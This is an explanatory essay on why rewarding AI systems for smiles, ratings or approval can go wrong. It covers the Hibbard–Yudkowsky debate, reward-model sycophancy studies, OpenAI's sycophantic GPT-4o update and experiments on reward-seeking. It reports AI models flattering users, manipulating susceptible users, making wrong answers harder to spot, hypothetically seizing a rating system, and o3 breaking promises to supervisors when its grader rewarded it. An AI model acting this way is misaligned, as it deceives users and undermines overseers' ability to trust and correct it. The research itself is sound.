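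In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates how many rules can fit the same examples. A 256-by-256 black-and white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule labels each image "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules.

An image of four black-or-white pixels can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for sorting those images into "yes" and "no". Labelling one image eliminates half of the remaining rules. After ten different images have been labelled, 2⁶ = 64 rules remain, and for each of the six unlabelled images, half of those rules give "yes" and half give "no".

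A learner therefore needs some built-in tendency to prefer certain rules, which researchers call an inductive bias. The count doesn't show that this bias will be bad. The same calculation applies to telling cats from dogs, which neural networks learn to do very well on new photographs. According to Yudkowsky, smiles are harder because people's idea of a good outcome depends on many values, some of which matter only in cases nobody has met before. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that decision.

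The AI's growing power adds to the difficulty. In his first reply, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that a young AI cannot make vast numbers of molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, he argued, the smiling molecules would far outweigh a few frowning programmers.

### The story about the tanks

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

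The story may well be false. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's history, concludes that the events probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version published in 1992 that already called it a legend. Details such as the weather and the time of day vary between tellings. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to have started it. He recalled that decades earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles, a speaker described a network that could detect tanks, and he stood up and said it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. In his version, the tanks were in the sunny picture.

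So the story is not evidence about how often networks fail in this way. Hibbard objected instead that the Army's network was primitive and had nothing to do with his proposal. But if the training photographs with tanks all have cloudy skies and the others don't, a network of any size can classify them all correctly by detecting clouds. Yudkowsky added that the researchers might equally have wanted a weather detector and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

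### Asking people what happiness is

Hibbard had already changed his design before the 2006 exchange. In 2004 he proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with its judgements. The second would learn how to act, and be rewarded for producing happiness as the first set defined it. Hibbard said he now rejected a fixed recogniser, though he wasn't sure that one would inevitably lead to disaster.

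Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw. A machine rewarded for human agreement might build tiny loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories* he imagines it mass-producing things that resemble programmers and call hydrogen atoms happy, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

The revision does have the advantage that people could correct the recogniser when it met something new, such as a very realistic doll, instead of having to foresee every case. The corrections would help only while they came from real people who could answer freely. Hibbard's design also uses the machine's current definition of a human to determine whose agreement counts. If the machine ever classified the dolls as people, it could count their responses as human approval of its later mistakes.

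Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of the plan, in which the machine would recognise emotions as well as any human does. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people. It would average happiness across people, so that it could not raise the total just by increasing the population, and it would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. They address some obvious problems, but they all depend on the machine already measuring happiness in the intended way.

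### Two ways to end up with forced smiles

Yudkowsky's essay also argues that Hibbard's design could fail even if the machine learned to recognise human smiles perfectly, without mistaking paint, molecules or dolls for them. A sufficiently powerful machine could still earn its reward by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. In a later comment thread, Yudkowsky noted that the problem for Hibbard's proposal is worse if the machine understands the difference between smiles and happiness, because the design rewards smiles.

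In that case the reward function is misspecified, because it rewards forced smiles, which the designer did not want. But an AI might also pursue forced smiles when its reward function does not reward them, because it learned the wrong target in training and so has a misgeneralised goal. Byrnes (2025) draws the same distinction in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, using the terms "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization".

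Suppose an AI is trained to entertain one person. Every good joke makes the person happy, and the person smiles and then presses a button that gives the AI its reward. Because these things always occur together in training, the AI could learn to pursue any of them. The table shows what would satisfy each target in new situations.

| What the AI pursues | Photograph of a smile | Coerced smile | Happy person who isn't smiling |
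|---|---|---|---|
| Anything shaped like a smile | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| A smile on a living face | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| A happy person | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| A button press | Satisfied only if someone presses | Satisfied only if someone presses | Satisfied only if someone presses |

If an AI coerces people into smiling, whether its reward is to blame depends on what controls that reward. A camera and smile recogniser would give full reward for a coerced smile. But if a person controls the reward with a button, and would never willingly press it after being coerced, then an AI that coerces smiles is giving up reward, so it must have learned to pursue smiles themselves.

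An AI that pursues button presses might instead ignore smiles and force the person to press the button, or press it itself. Pressing the button produces reward no matter who does it or why, so this reward would also be misspecified.

The two faults need different repairs. A designer can try to fix a misspecified reward by measuring something closer to happiness. To prevent a misgeneralised goal, the designer has to vary the training, for example by giving no reward for photographs of smiles and rewarding the AI when people are contented but not smiling. Some of the most important cases are hard to include, because nobody could safely give an AI real power over everyone's face during training to see what it would do.

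### Does rewarding smiles produce a wish for smiles?

Alex Turner, who argued that genes cannot point directly at learned ideas, posed a version of this problem to other researchers in 2022. He imagined a robot controlled by a huge neural network and trained by someone who watches through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the robot does something that makes them smile. He asked what the robot would do once this training had made it generally intelligent.

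Two common answers were that the robot would kill the person and press the button forever, and that it would paralyse the person's face into a smile. Turner thought both were improbable and that the second in particular rested on a large, unsupported claim. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Those computations need not add up to one overriding wish, and such a wish need not be about smiling just because that is what a human observer notices most.

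Turner expected something messier, a collection of tendencies that different situations would activate, such as telling a joke when a person is nearby. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it would be very hard to train an agent whose settled values concern only the quantities people usually suggest, such as the number of happy people or the amount of reward. The agent might also care, for example, about how often it had to look at a cube in a blue room. Turner still thought something would probably go wrong, but he didn't know what.

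John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that Turner had left out compression. A trained network has many parameters, and a policy that uses few of them leaves the rest free to take any value, so more networks implement a compact policy than a complicated one. Suppose a tiny network has 30 parameters, each either 0 or 1. If a compact policy fixes 10 of them and a more complicated one fixes 15, then 2²⁰ networks implement the first and 2¹⁵ implement the second, so a random search would find the compact policy 32 times as often.

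Wentworth concluded that training would favour a general way of solving problems and a small number of simple goals. He guessed that human values grow out of only a few dozen simple things. The robot's goals would have to match the reward almost perfectly during training, since otherwise training would replace them with goals that matched better. He did not claim that the robot would want smiles, because other goals might be just as simple and fit the training just as well. But he thought he could rule out Turner's loose collection of tendencies.

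Turner and other commenters had several answers:

- Planning from scratch in every situation is slow. Storing the results of earlier thinking as habits saves time, and a network that makes a fixed number of calculations before each action may have no choice.
- The kind of simplicity that training favours may not be the kind that Wentworth had in mind. A policy that is short to describe as a computer program can be awkward to build into a network, and a bundle of rough rules can be easy.
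- Training doesn't pick networks at random. It changes one network step by step, so habits that form early can keep better ones from developing. One commenter suggested that a new strategy ten times as good might replace an old one, while a strategy 1.1 times as good might never get enough practice.
- A compact rule might generate different goals in different situations, so compactness does not require a single fixed goal.
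- People are the one known example of general intelligence, and they don't spend every moment planning for one simple goal.

Wentworth and Turner disagreed less than they first appeared to. Wentworth said the important thing was a general problem-solving routine that could work towards almost any goal, and that this routine might include stored solutions and rules of thumb. Turner said this was roughly what he had meant. One commenter who agreed with Wentworth expected such a routine only after training on a great many tasks, and thought Turner's mixture was more likely if the network learned only how to make people smile.

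Another commenter argued that modern systems are different because a language model has already read about reward buttons and about AIs told to make people smile. It might recognise its situation, act out the story of a machine that goes for the button, and then be rewarded for doing so. Turner answered that knowing about a reward is different from wanting it, just as people can know about dopamine without wanting it. He is right about that, but if the story leads the model to try for the button even once and it succeeds, the reward would strengthen whatever produced the attempt.

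The exchange leaves Yudkowsky's prediction with less support than the vivid smiley faces suggest. The argument that Hibbard's reward function would reward forced smiles stands, since it depends only on what the recogniser measures. The prediction that the machine would force people to smile also assumes that its desires come to match its reward closely, or happen to generalise in that direction. Wentworth's argument makes a close match more plausible for a system that learns many tasks and masters them, but it doesn't establish which of the equally compact targets the system would end up with.

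### Letting users adjust the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton revived the idea of rewarding an AI for its effects on people. They expect future AI systems to learn mainly by acting in the world, with rewards based on the results. They contrast this with current practice, in which an expert often judges an AI's suggestion without trying it. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than someone's opinion of the recipe.

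They recognise that no single measurement would make an AI do what its users want, so they propose a reward function that adapts:

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. A neural network chooses relevant measurements, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and combines them into a reward.
3. The AI learns to increase that reward.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and the network changes the combination.

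In a podcast, Silver applied this to the thought experiment about an AI that covers the world with paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He said the AI would change course as soon as the paperclips started to upset people if its overall goal were human well-being and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed much more research.

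Byrnes replied that an AI could force those signals too. If the AI is rewarded for steps on a user's wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or make the user exercise under threat of death. If it is rewarded for signs of happiness, it could force people to show them or alter people so that they show more. Hibbard's critics had said much the same about smiles two decades earlier.

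User feedback would easily fix the paint shaker problem. The user would notice the missing tracker and complain, and engineers would change the reward. Byrnes accepts that engineers can keep correcting AI systems this way for some time, but he expects the method to fail once an AI plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle.

A made-up example shows how suddenly that could happen. Suppose an AI pursues high ratings from its user over the next 1,000 days. Honest help gets an average rating of 0.8 a day, or 800 in total. If the AI seized control of the rating system, it would get 1 a day, or 1,000, but if it tried and failed, the engineers would shut it down and it would get nothing. Trying would therefore get more than honest help, on average, only if the chance of success were above 80 per cent. That chance could rise from 1 per cent to 79 per cent without any change in the AI's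 behaviour. Its users would see years of honest help and might reasonably conclude that the feedback was working.

The example assumes that the AI pursues ratings and plans far ahead, so Turner's doubts apply to it. Byrnes's account of learning also allows for an AI that doesn't pursue its reward, just as some people avoid addictive drugs. But he points out that the comparison should worry a programmer. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant, and an AI that similarly edited its reward function to suit its current desires would be much harder to predict or correct.

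Silver and Sutton could say that their proposal has two levels, and that the user's satisfaction determines which measurements count. Byrnes imagines a system that weighs 100 measurements, including the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of likes on Facebook. He argues that if every possible weighting would reward some dangerous behaviour, a clever method of choosing between them doesn't help. If instead the user's feedback is the real reward, the AI can get more reward by controlling that feedback.

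Byrnes gives examples but does not prove that every weighting is dangerous. He invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function that he cannot find a way to exploit. This is fair, since they are proposing to build the system, but his failure to think of a safe reward function is limited evidence that none exists. He thinks a solution probably exists, because most people have a reward system that makes them care about others.

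His argument is also about a particular kind of AI, an agent that learns almost everything by pursuing reward. He thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence of good behaviour, because they learn it largely by imitating human writing. He would give much less weight to the same kindness in an agent trained by reward, since it could be nice to people simply because being nice was rewarded.

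### Ice cream, sucralose and bear fat

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case from superstimuli in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the chapter argues that evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, but did so by making them enjoy the taste of sugar. Once people had the technology, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Companies likewise train AI systems with outward signs such as human approval. A more powerful AI might find that it could get more of those signs by drugging people, or it might have acquired a stranger preference that has as little to do with human welfare as sucralose has to do with food.

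In the Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares explains why he isn't reassured by how helpful chatbots usually are. If a chatbot gets a thumbs up for answers that both help and flatter the user, the training does not show which of the two it should pursue. Good behaviour in ordinary use fits both the theory that the chatbot wants to help and the theory that it wants something merely correlated with helping. He therefore gives more weight to unusual cases, such as chatbots that encouraged people's delusions.

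Soares separates the problem of choosing what an AI should aim for from the problem of getting it to aim for that. He thinks the second is more pressing today, but he admits that flattery is hard to assign to either problem. The users who gave thumbs up may have been rewarding flattery, in which case the reward was misspecified. If they were rewarding help, and the chatbot learned flattery because it was easier, then the chatbot has a misgeneralised goal.

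Sucralose is a less convincing example than it first appears. Mice soon switch from sweetener to sugar, and people who choose a diet drink to avoid calories know that its sweetness comes without them.

Yudkowsky had earlier claimed that ice cream exceeds anything in the ancestral diet. The book also uses ice cream, but as an example of a taste that is hard to predict. It suggests that aliens who knew evolution had favoured a liking for fat, sugar and salt might expect people to love bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but would not think of ice cream. Similarly, engineers who know how they trained an AI may be unable to predict what it will make once it has more options.

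*And it was surprisingly good* (2025) describes how a blogger ordered a jar of rendered bear fat from a company in Vermont and served it with honey and salt at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. About ten people tried it, and the six who filled in a survey gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10, the same as ice cream. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equally.

The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat and were comparing it with their memory of ice cream. Even so, the aliens' prediction seems to have been quite good, since people do enjoy foods that are fatty, sweet and salty. The blogger thinks part of the book's argument still holds, because supermarkets sell ice cream and not bear fat, and knowing what people would like isn't enough to predict what they will produce.

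A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky suspected that some of his readers were determined to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody was selling the bear fat if it was so delicious. Others answered that bears are harder to farm than cows. One commenter added that people struggle to digest large amounts of pure fat, whereas cream mixes easily with water, and argued that the aliens could have worked out much of this with a little effort. Another replied that such explanations come easily to people who already know about ice cream.

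The dispute affects how much the analogy can prove. If only the details of an AI's goals are unpredictable, its makers might still predict that it will pursue something close to approval, just as the aliens could predict that people would like fatty and sweet food. That prediction could help them prepare. Unpredictability alone supports only uncertainty about what an AI will do. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that very few of the goals an AI might acquire would leave people better off or even alive.

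### Comparing evolution, learning and AI training

The food analogy compares AI training with evolution. Critics often object that training should instead be compared with the learning an animal does during its life. The three processes change different things.

| | Evolution | Learning during a lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which shape the brain, its learning rules and its innate rewards | Connections in one brain | The network's parameters |
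| What guides the changes | Survival and reproduction | Innate rewards and mistaken predictions | Examples and rewards that engineers choose |
| What lasts | Inherited genes | What the individual remembers | Parameters, which engineers can copy |
| Can anyone foresee a problem and step in? | No | Parents and teachers, to some extent | Engineers, if they notice it in time |

*natural selection vs gradient descent* states the objection using the first row. Natural selection shapes the brain's design and the rules by which it learns. Gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, so it is more like the learning that happens inside one brain. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that an animal's death erases everything it has learned, so only genes can pass information on. AI training, by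 contrast, builds on what the network has already learned.

On this view, people like ice cream because they ate some and found it rewarding. Evolution never rewarded anyone for eating a particular dessert, whereas an engineer who rewards an AI for a particular kind of answer shapes its behaviour much more directly. But direct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, since rats and pigeons can learn within a single lifetime to pursue a lever or a light instead of food. Replacing evolution with lifetime learning therefore removes one reason to expect misgeneralised goals but leaves others.

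*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has a purpose and can look at the results. If a line of friendly dogs turns out to bite strangers, the breeder can stop breeding from it. Natural selection could not account for contraception before people invented it. The comparison works less well for an AI that behaves differently when it has more power, because a breeder can't select against behavior that the animals haven't yet had the chance to show.

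The dialogue *The Standard Analogy* includes a defence of the comparison with evolution, on the grounds that the differences between gradient descent and natural selection don't matter here. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but fitness is not among the motives people use to choose their plans. Parental love now leads to fewer descendants than it once did, because parents have other ways to look after their children.

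*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the claim about motives. Many people want children who take after them, which for evolution's purposes amounts to wanting to pass on their genes. The essay considers people at least somewhat aligned with that goal. Falling birth rates show that the alignment is loose, but not that it never existed.

Another difference is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a desire. A language model has been trained on millions of descriptions of people being helpful before anyone rewards it for helping. The intended concept is therefore at least available for reward training to reinforce, but the concepts of flattery, high ratings and appearing helpful are available too.

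## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

Engineers have already rewarded AI systems for smiles, on a small scale. In 2018 Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded people's faces as they looked at drawings by Sketch-RNN, a neural network that makes simple sketches. They used the recordings to steer the network towards sketches that it predicted would get more positive expressions. New viewers rated these sketches more highly and showed more positive expressions. The system could affect a face only by drawing something, so it could get a smile only by pleasing or amusing someone.

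In 2019 Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations, rewarding them partly for how positive the other person's replies sounded. Chatbots that learned from reward alone drifted from normal language. The researchers prevented this by penalising a chatbot for straying too far from a model trained to imitate human dialogue. Most later methods of training language models on human approval include a similar penalty.

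In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the trained agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, since it was given only for reaching the coin, and it involved no human approval. The agent had learned a misgeneralised goal. Placing the coin at random in about 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

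### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People cannot rate every answer that a language model produces in training. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict human judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices.
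3. The language model writes new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual way to relate scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and adding 10 to both changes nothing.

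*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One states that research has shown several benefits. The other praises the user for asking such an insightful question and agrees enthusiastically. If the reward model scores the plain answer 1.0 and the flattering one 1.5, the difference is 0.5, and the formula predicts that a person will choose the flattering answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62.

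If the person chooses the flattering answer, training widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the person chooses the plain answer, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.62, because that choice was more surprising. These adjustments balance when people choose flattery 62 per cent of the time. The reward model learns how often people chose answers like the flattering one, but the choices don't record whether they liked the praise, the length or the facts.

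### What reward models prefer

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured such preferences by using a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length. They tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature. The models preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs and longer answers in 60.1 per cent. Across all features, their preferences conflicted with the majority of human judges 39.4 per cent of the time.

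People usually shared the reward models' preference for lists, so it is less of a mistake than it looks. The models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 per cent of pairs for lists, but in more than 50 per cent for vague answers and for answers full of jargon.

In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.64. Training a language model to raise its score doesn't hold its use of lists at 65.5 per cent, because the answer with a list scores higher every time if everything else is equal.

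The chatbots preferred the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. People preferred it in about 50 per cent, and the reward models' rate was close to people's.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested sycophancy more strictly, using questions with known answers. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

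| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A reward model that responded only to accuracy would score 0 per cent in the first column and 100 per cent in the second. Even the best of the five favoured the user's mistake on nearly a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer.

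Expressions of doubt also lowered an answer's score. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for sounding confident, whether or not its answer is likely to be correct.

The preference for length has partly reversed. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between incorrect and correct solutions to school maths problems, with each correct solution in a short and a long version. The oldest model was much more likely to choose the correct solution when it was long. Several newer models, whose makers had selected training data to remove this bias, penalised long solutions and sometimes preferred a short wrong one.

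Other researchers have found narrower preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and bold text among the features that can affect a reward model's score. The tests in *BiasReducer* (2026) cover seven superficial qualities, including an authoritative tone and positive sentiment, so researchers were still studying the problem in September 2026.

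### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases involving length and expressions of doubt by finding the direction in its internal activity that corresponded to each and removing it. This did not work for sycophancy, because making the reward model agree less with wrong suggestions also made it agree less with correct ones, or caused other problems. Agreement with the user is often a sign of a good answer, since users are often right.

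Correcting the reward can also change which cue a language model exploits. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy on these questions unchanged. The penalty did not affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the correction had worked.

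Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out this kind of substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. A language model trained on the corrected reward will produce answers that differ from those in the test, and the reward model's mistakes on these new answers are the ones that matter. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward and then measuring several features of its answers at once.

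A reward model's training data covers only answers that people have compared. As in feed ranking, optimisation can search for high-scoring answers outside that range.

### When a reward model confuses means with ends

A reward model can also make the mistake of treating a useful step as if it were the goal. The agent that stayed on a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge was collecting reward for a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that even a little of this confusion can cause misalignment.

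In its example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, then a goal with a reward of 20, after which it returns to the ordinary state. If a full round trip takes 100 steps on average, an agent following the best policy keeps making the trip and receives an average reward of (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step.

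Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Under this reward, round trips earn (20 + 1)/100 = 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. The error is small compared with the goal's reward of 20, but the agent can collect the mistaken reward on every step and the goal's reward only once every 100 steps.

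People's choices naturally produce this kind of error. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only when it reaches a treasure. If someone compares two short clips and the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either, they will prefer the clip in which it moves closer. The standard method is based on the assumption that people choose by adding up the rewards within each clip, so it assigns reward to moving closer. In an idealised case, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, the method learns the value function and uses it as the reward.

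Van Roy describes a fix in which the predicted choice depends on the rewards in the clip plus the value of the situation at the end, so the system learns reward and value separately. It is unclear whether this would work well enough in complicated settings, since even slightly confusing the two causes failure in the three-state example.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and a reward model trained on choices between therapy transcripts might come to reward these short successes for their own sake. The AI could then get more reward by arranging one-minute successes forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming. A provider would probably notice and fix this particular problem.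 The paper's main theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper's definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward models. The paper therefore identifies a risk but doesn't show how common it is.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on a reward model can exaggerate people's preferences. In an idealised version of the method, the trained model produces answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

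π₀(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y))

where

- π₀(y|x) is the probability of that answer before reward training;
- r(x, y) is its score from the reward model;
- β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

Training can turn a mild preference in the data into an almost fixed habit. Suppose a user makes a false claim, the original model would agree with it 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, as in the exercise example, where people preferred flattery 62 per cent of the time. The odds of agreeing start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(0.5β). The model then agrees 29 per cent of the time if β = 1, 65 per cent if β = 4 and 97 per cent if β = 10.

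To see how often the reward favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers rose, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

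A reward model can cause problems even if it does not favour agreement overall. On most prompts in this experiment, optimisation made the answers more truthful.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

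In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become overly supportive but disingenuous. In a longer account in May, it described several changes that had seemed beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

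The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Thumbs-up ratings may be particularly likely to reward agreement, because users give them to answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person is more likely to share any mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this directly.

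OpenAI's account describes what behavior the training rewarded, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was pursuing thumbs-up ratings. A model that had become more inclined to praise people would have behaved the same way, just as a gull chick can peck at a red rod without seeking anything beyond it. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

### Convincing people and manipulating them

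Controlled experiments show more clearly how this kind of reward changes behaviour. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct.

Training made people more likely to accept the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. The trained models started to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple checks people were likely to run.

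The models' reward depended on what an evaluator would approve, not on deceiving anyone, but they could gain approval by making an error harder to spot instead of correcting it. This would presumably have worked less well if the evaluators had had more time or a better way to check the programs.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied feedback from users instead of evaluators. They trained a language model in simulated conversations about subjects such as personal problems and travel bookings. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Some simulated users would rate harmful replies highly, such as encouragement to return to a drug they had quit.

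The trained model learned to give manipulative replies to susceptible users. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else, so a developer who tested it on ordinary users would have seen little wrong. Adding safety examples to the training or filtering out bad replies sometimes helped, but in some cases the manipulation only became more subtle.

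The model had learned which users would reward which replies. If it had learned a general habit of encouraging people, it would have encouraged everyone. Its behavior fits a model that pursues high ratings, but it also fits one that follows narrower rules, such as encouraging users who sound a certain way. The users were also simulated, and real people may be harder to classify from a few messages.

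### Biases a model has only read about

An experimenter can test whether a model is repeating a habit or pursuing a target by changing what it believes about the reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Samuel Marks and colleagues did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model documents about the biases of reward models and trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents.

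If training had only strengthened particular tricks, the model should have used just those. But it also exploited a bias it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had to combine what it had read with something more general, such as a tendency to do what reward models favour. Adams and Dickinson's rats likewise learned separately that pressing a lever produced pellets and that the pellets made them ill, and they combined the two when they pressed less.

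The researchers set out to create a model with a hidden objective, so the result shows at most that a model can acquire this target, not that ordinary training produces it. The model might instead have learned to act like the kind of AI that has such biases, without aiming at a reward model's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that a model can imitate behaviour that its training documents attribute to AIs. Even if approval was the target, the model might have pursued it for its own sake or as a means to something else.

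### Changing beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a later study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It examined reward-seeking, which it defines as a model acting on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The study used documents that described only what various people and systems preferred.

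Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. The first copy read that the grader favoured one style of computer code and that users favoured another. The second read the reverse. Both styles worked equally well. If each copy wrote code in the style described in its documents as the grader's favourite, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

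The grader's and user's preferences had to conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and models often inferred that everyone else shared them. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

The main results came from o3, an OpenAI model trained heavily by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions saved during a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

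They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
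|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn reward. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it was not simply less honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

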